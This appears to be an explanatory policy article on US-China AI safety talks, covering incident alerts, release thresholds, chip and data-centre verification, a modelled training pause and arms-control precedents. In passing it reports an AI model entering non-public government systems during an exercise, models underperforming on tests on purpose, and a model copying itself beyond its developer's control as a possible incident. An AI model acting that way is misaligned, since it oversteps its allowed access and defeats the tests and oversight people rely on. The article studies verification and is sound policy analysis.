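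Both governments said the next round would take place by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those subjects.

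Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the AI dialogue due that month, or what they decided if they did. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

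### What the incident channel leaves open

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger an alert, or how a government should respond to one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

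An incident from June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or American espionage. An alert from Washington could help, but the officials might suspect it was a cover story.

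The American government also can't warn anyone about an accident it hasn't heard of, and companies can be slow to report accidents, as Anthropic was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. China's reporting deadlines are shorter, so Beijing may learn of an accident sooner. But it has made no public promise about how quickly it would tell Washington.

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 on specific events that required a warning. These included any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. A comparable list for AI might include an agent that breaks into foreign government computers, or a model that copies itself outside its developer's control.

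An incident channel also works only if both sides answer, and one side will be most tempted not to answer in the kind of crisis where the channel is most useful. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

### Five possible agreements

The governments could agree on much more than alerts. The options below start with the least demanding.

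| Agreement | What each side would check | How | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Whether the other reports its serious accidents | Comparing alerts with what victims, journalists and spies find | Accidents that never leave a lab |
| Shared testing methods | Whether both sides get the same results | Running the same tests on the same model | The best tests, and results for secret models |
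| Common release thresholds | Whether a model is safe enough to release under the agreed standard | Model tests before release | A model's full abilities, and its use inside the company |
| Limits on training | How many chips each side has and what they are doing | Chip counts, data-centre inspections, power use | Small or undeclared data centres, and better algorithms |
| A verified pause | Whether work on more capable AI has stopped | All of these, plus audits of research | Small experiments and new ideas |

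**Shared testing methods** need little verification, because a country that learns a useful test benefits even if its rival ignores it. Access to models is unequal, though. American testers can download Moonshot's best model, but Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese testers would need a special arrangement to test American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive first.

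**Common release thresholds** would do most against misuse, where the risk depends on the least guarded capable model. For example, both countries could forbid companies to publish the weights of any model that can build complete cyberattacks without human help. This rule would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3. A company might give inspectors a weaker version of its model to test. If the weights are published, inspectors could catch this by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and published files. A closed model's file is never published, so inspectors would have to check the developer's servers.

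It is harder to know whether a test has revealed everything a model can do. A company could train its model to do badly on the agreed tests, and some models have done badly on purpose without being trained to. A release threshold also does not cover a dangerous model that a lab uses only for its own research, and loss of control may be most likely to begin during such internal use.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

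Limits on training would cover unreleased models too. To check compliance, each country would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for.

The count can start with sales records, since a few companies make most of the chips. But smuggling leaves gaps. If a server with eight advanced chips costs about $300,000, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would hold more than 60,000 chips. Foreigners also can't easily count the chips that Huawei makes in China. If export controls push Chinese companies towards those chips, as Jeffrey Ding fears, any later agreement will be harder to check.

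Large data centres are easier to find than individual chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate that monitors could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, such a site would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as roughly 12,000 American homes. Many ordinary factories use that much electricity, so inspectors could use power data to decide which sites to check, but could not confirm from it alone that a site is a data centre. The estimate rests on a single analysis, and researchers have done little work on how well a country could disguise a site.

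How useful it would be to detect sites of that size depends on what a country wants to hide. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to do the 10²⁶ calculations at which California's rules on frontier models begin. A secret site too small to detect would take even longer. But DeepSeek trained V3, which nearly matched GPT-4o in 2024, in about two months on 2,048 slightly weaker chips. Monitors could therefore probably find a huge secret training run but might miss smaller ones, and better algorithms keep increasing what a small site can do.

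The same chips in a declared data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors need a way to tell what the chips have been doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could then repeat a short part of the declared training and see whether it produced the same weights. They wouldn't have to check every chip, because if a country had moved 5% of its declared chips to forbidden work, a random check of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

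*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes limits on training compute and "hardware consolidation", the gathering of advanced chips in fewer places that inspectors can watch. It also recommends steps that governments could take well before agreeing on any limit, such as tracking chips and exchanging the locations of major data centres. These steps would not slow anyone's AI development, but without them a government that suddenly wanted a limit would have no way to check it.

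### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

A verified pause would be the most demanding of the five, because it would have to cover research as well as large training runs. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to detect an engineer working out a better algorithm at home. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check research and warns that publishing such methods could also help people evade them.

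In September 2026 the two governments had no joint plan for such a pause, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had written one. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, stop development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and companies would train models only in audited data centres.

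Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that an agreement would hold for five years. In it, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn and must rely on its own slower research.

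The leader therefore has up to 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that started cheating later would need less time to catch up.

| When the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months |

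The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. That limit rises to between 25 and 26 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, and to about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement at all. Rivals with equal compute also have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

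A limit on new chips could slow this process. It would also cost companies a lot of money, because they would have to stop building data centres they had already financed.

How much the pause reduces risk depends on what happens when it ends. In the same model, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for a year, and 29% if only the leader pauses for that year. The main benefit of an agreement is therefore that the pause can last longer. A two-year joint pause cuts the risk to 7%.

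But those figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes the most dangerous stage of development, as it would if the winner could protect everyone (a *q* of 100%). If the follower's own risk continues until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with the two-year pause. This estimate also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader and later resumes at full speed. A pause would then achieve little unless the countries also agreed on how careful to be afterwards.

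### Two arms-control precedents

Rivals can limit dangerous technology without trusting each other. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would hold no more than 6,000 warheads and a total of 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, as counted under the treaty's rules. The United States and Russia both met the limits by the December 2001 deadline. They exchanged lists of their weapons, watched each other by satellite and sent inspectors to each other's bases. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid the warheads' design.

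Gan notes that American planners divided verification into gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and responding in time. START left a fair amount of room for error in all three, because missiles were hard to hide in large numbers and a few dozen extra ones would have changed little between countries with thousands of warheads. With AI, one hidden training run might matter a great deal if it produced a system that could speed up its own development.

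The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was breaking at Sverdlovsk, shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly worked on weapons and came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention let countries complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

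In terms of Gan's game, timely detection was unlikely and an effective response was even less likely. Soviet scientists also suspected that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Inspections can therefore also help an honest country by removing its rival's excuse for cheating.

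In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the inspections wouldn't reliably catch cheats and could expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence programmes. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to letting Chinese inspectors into their data centres.

### What each side suspects

Many Chinese observers think American talk of safety is a way to hold China back, and they have some grounds. The US rule restricting China's remote use of advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A pause would also preserve the American lead, because both countries would stop where they were.

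A common ceiling would be fairer to China than a freeze. If both countries agreed not to go beyond the level of today's best models, American labs would have to stop first and Chinese labs could catch up. Many Americans would dislike that, but Chinese officials have little reason to sign a deal that keeps their country permanently behind. China also has an interest in safety apart from American pressure, since its own national guidance warns about loss of control. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it is willing to continue talks with the United States, although it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules.

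American sceptics expect China to sign an agreement and then break it. They can cite smuggled chips, the fake accounts used for distillation, and the Soviet example. The smuggling and fake accounts involved Chinese companies breaking American rules, not a treaty their government had signed, but they show how easily such rules can fail. The best reply is that an agreement should last only as long as the United States could catch a violation and restart in time, so that it does not depend on Chinese goodwill. On Gan's figures, that is possible for a year or two. Longer agreements would need cheaper monitoring or regular dates at which both sides decide whether to continue.

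China has similar reasons to doubt the United States. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The leading American labs also have more compute, which would give Chinese inspectors more to check, and keep their weights secret, which would leave the inspectors with less information. No federal law limits the size of the models American companies may train, and Trump has rejected global rules for AI, so China could reasonably ask how the United States would enforce its side of the deal.

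A full list of data centres would help each country check the other, but it would also identify targets for sabotage. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so sharing locations would reveal less than it seems to. Giving inspectors access to what happens inside is more dangerous, because an inspector who could see a model's weights might be able to steal them. Gan's price for monitoring includes equipment and staff but not this loss of security. Doubling the price is enough to rule out an agreement in the example, so ways to check a data centre without exposing its secrets might help a future pause more than another round of talks would.
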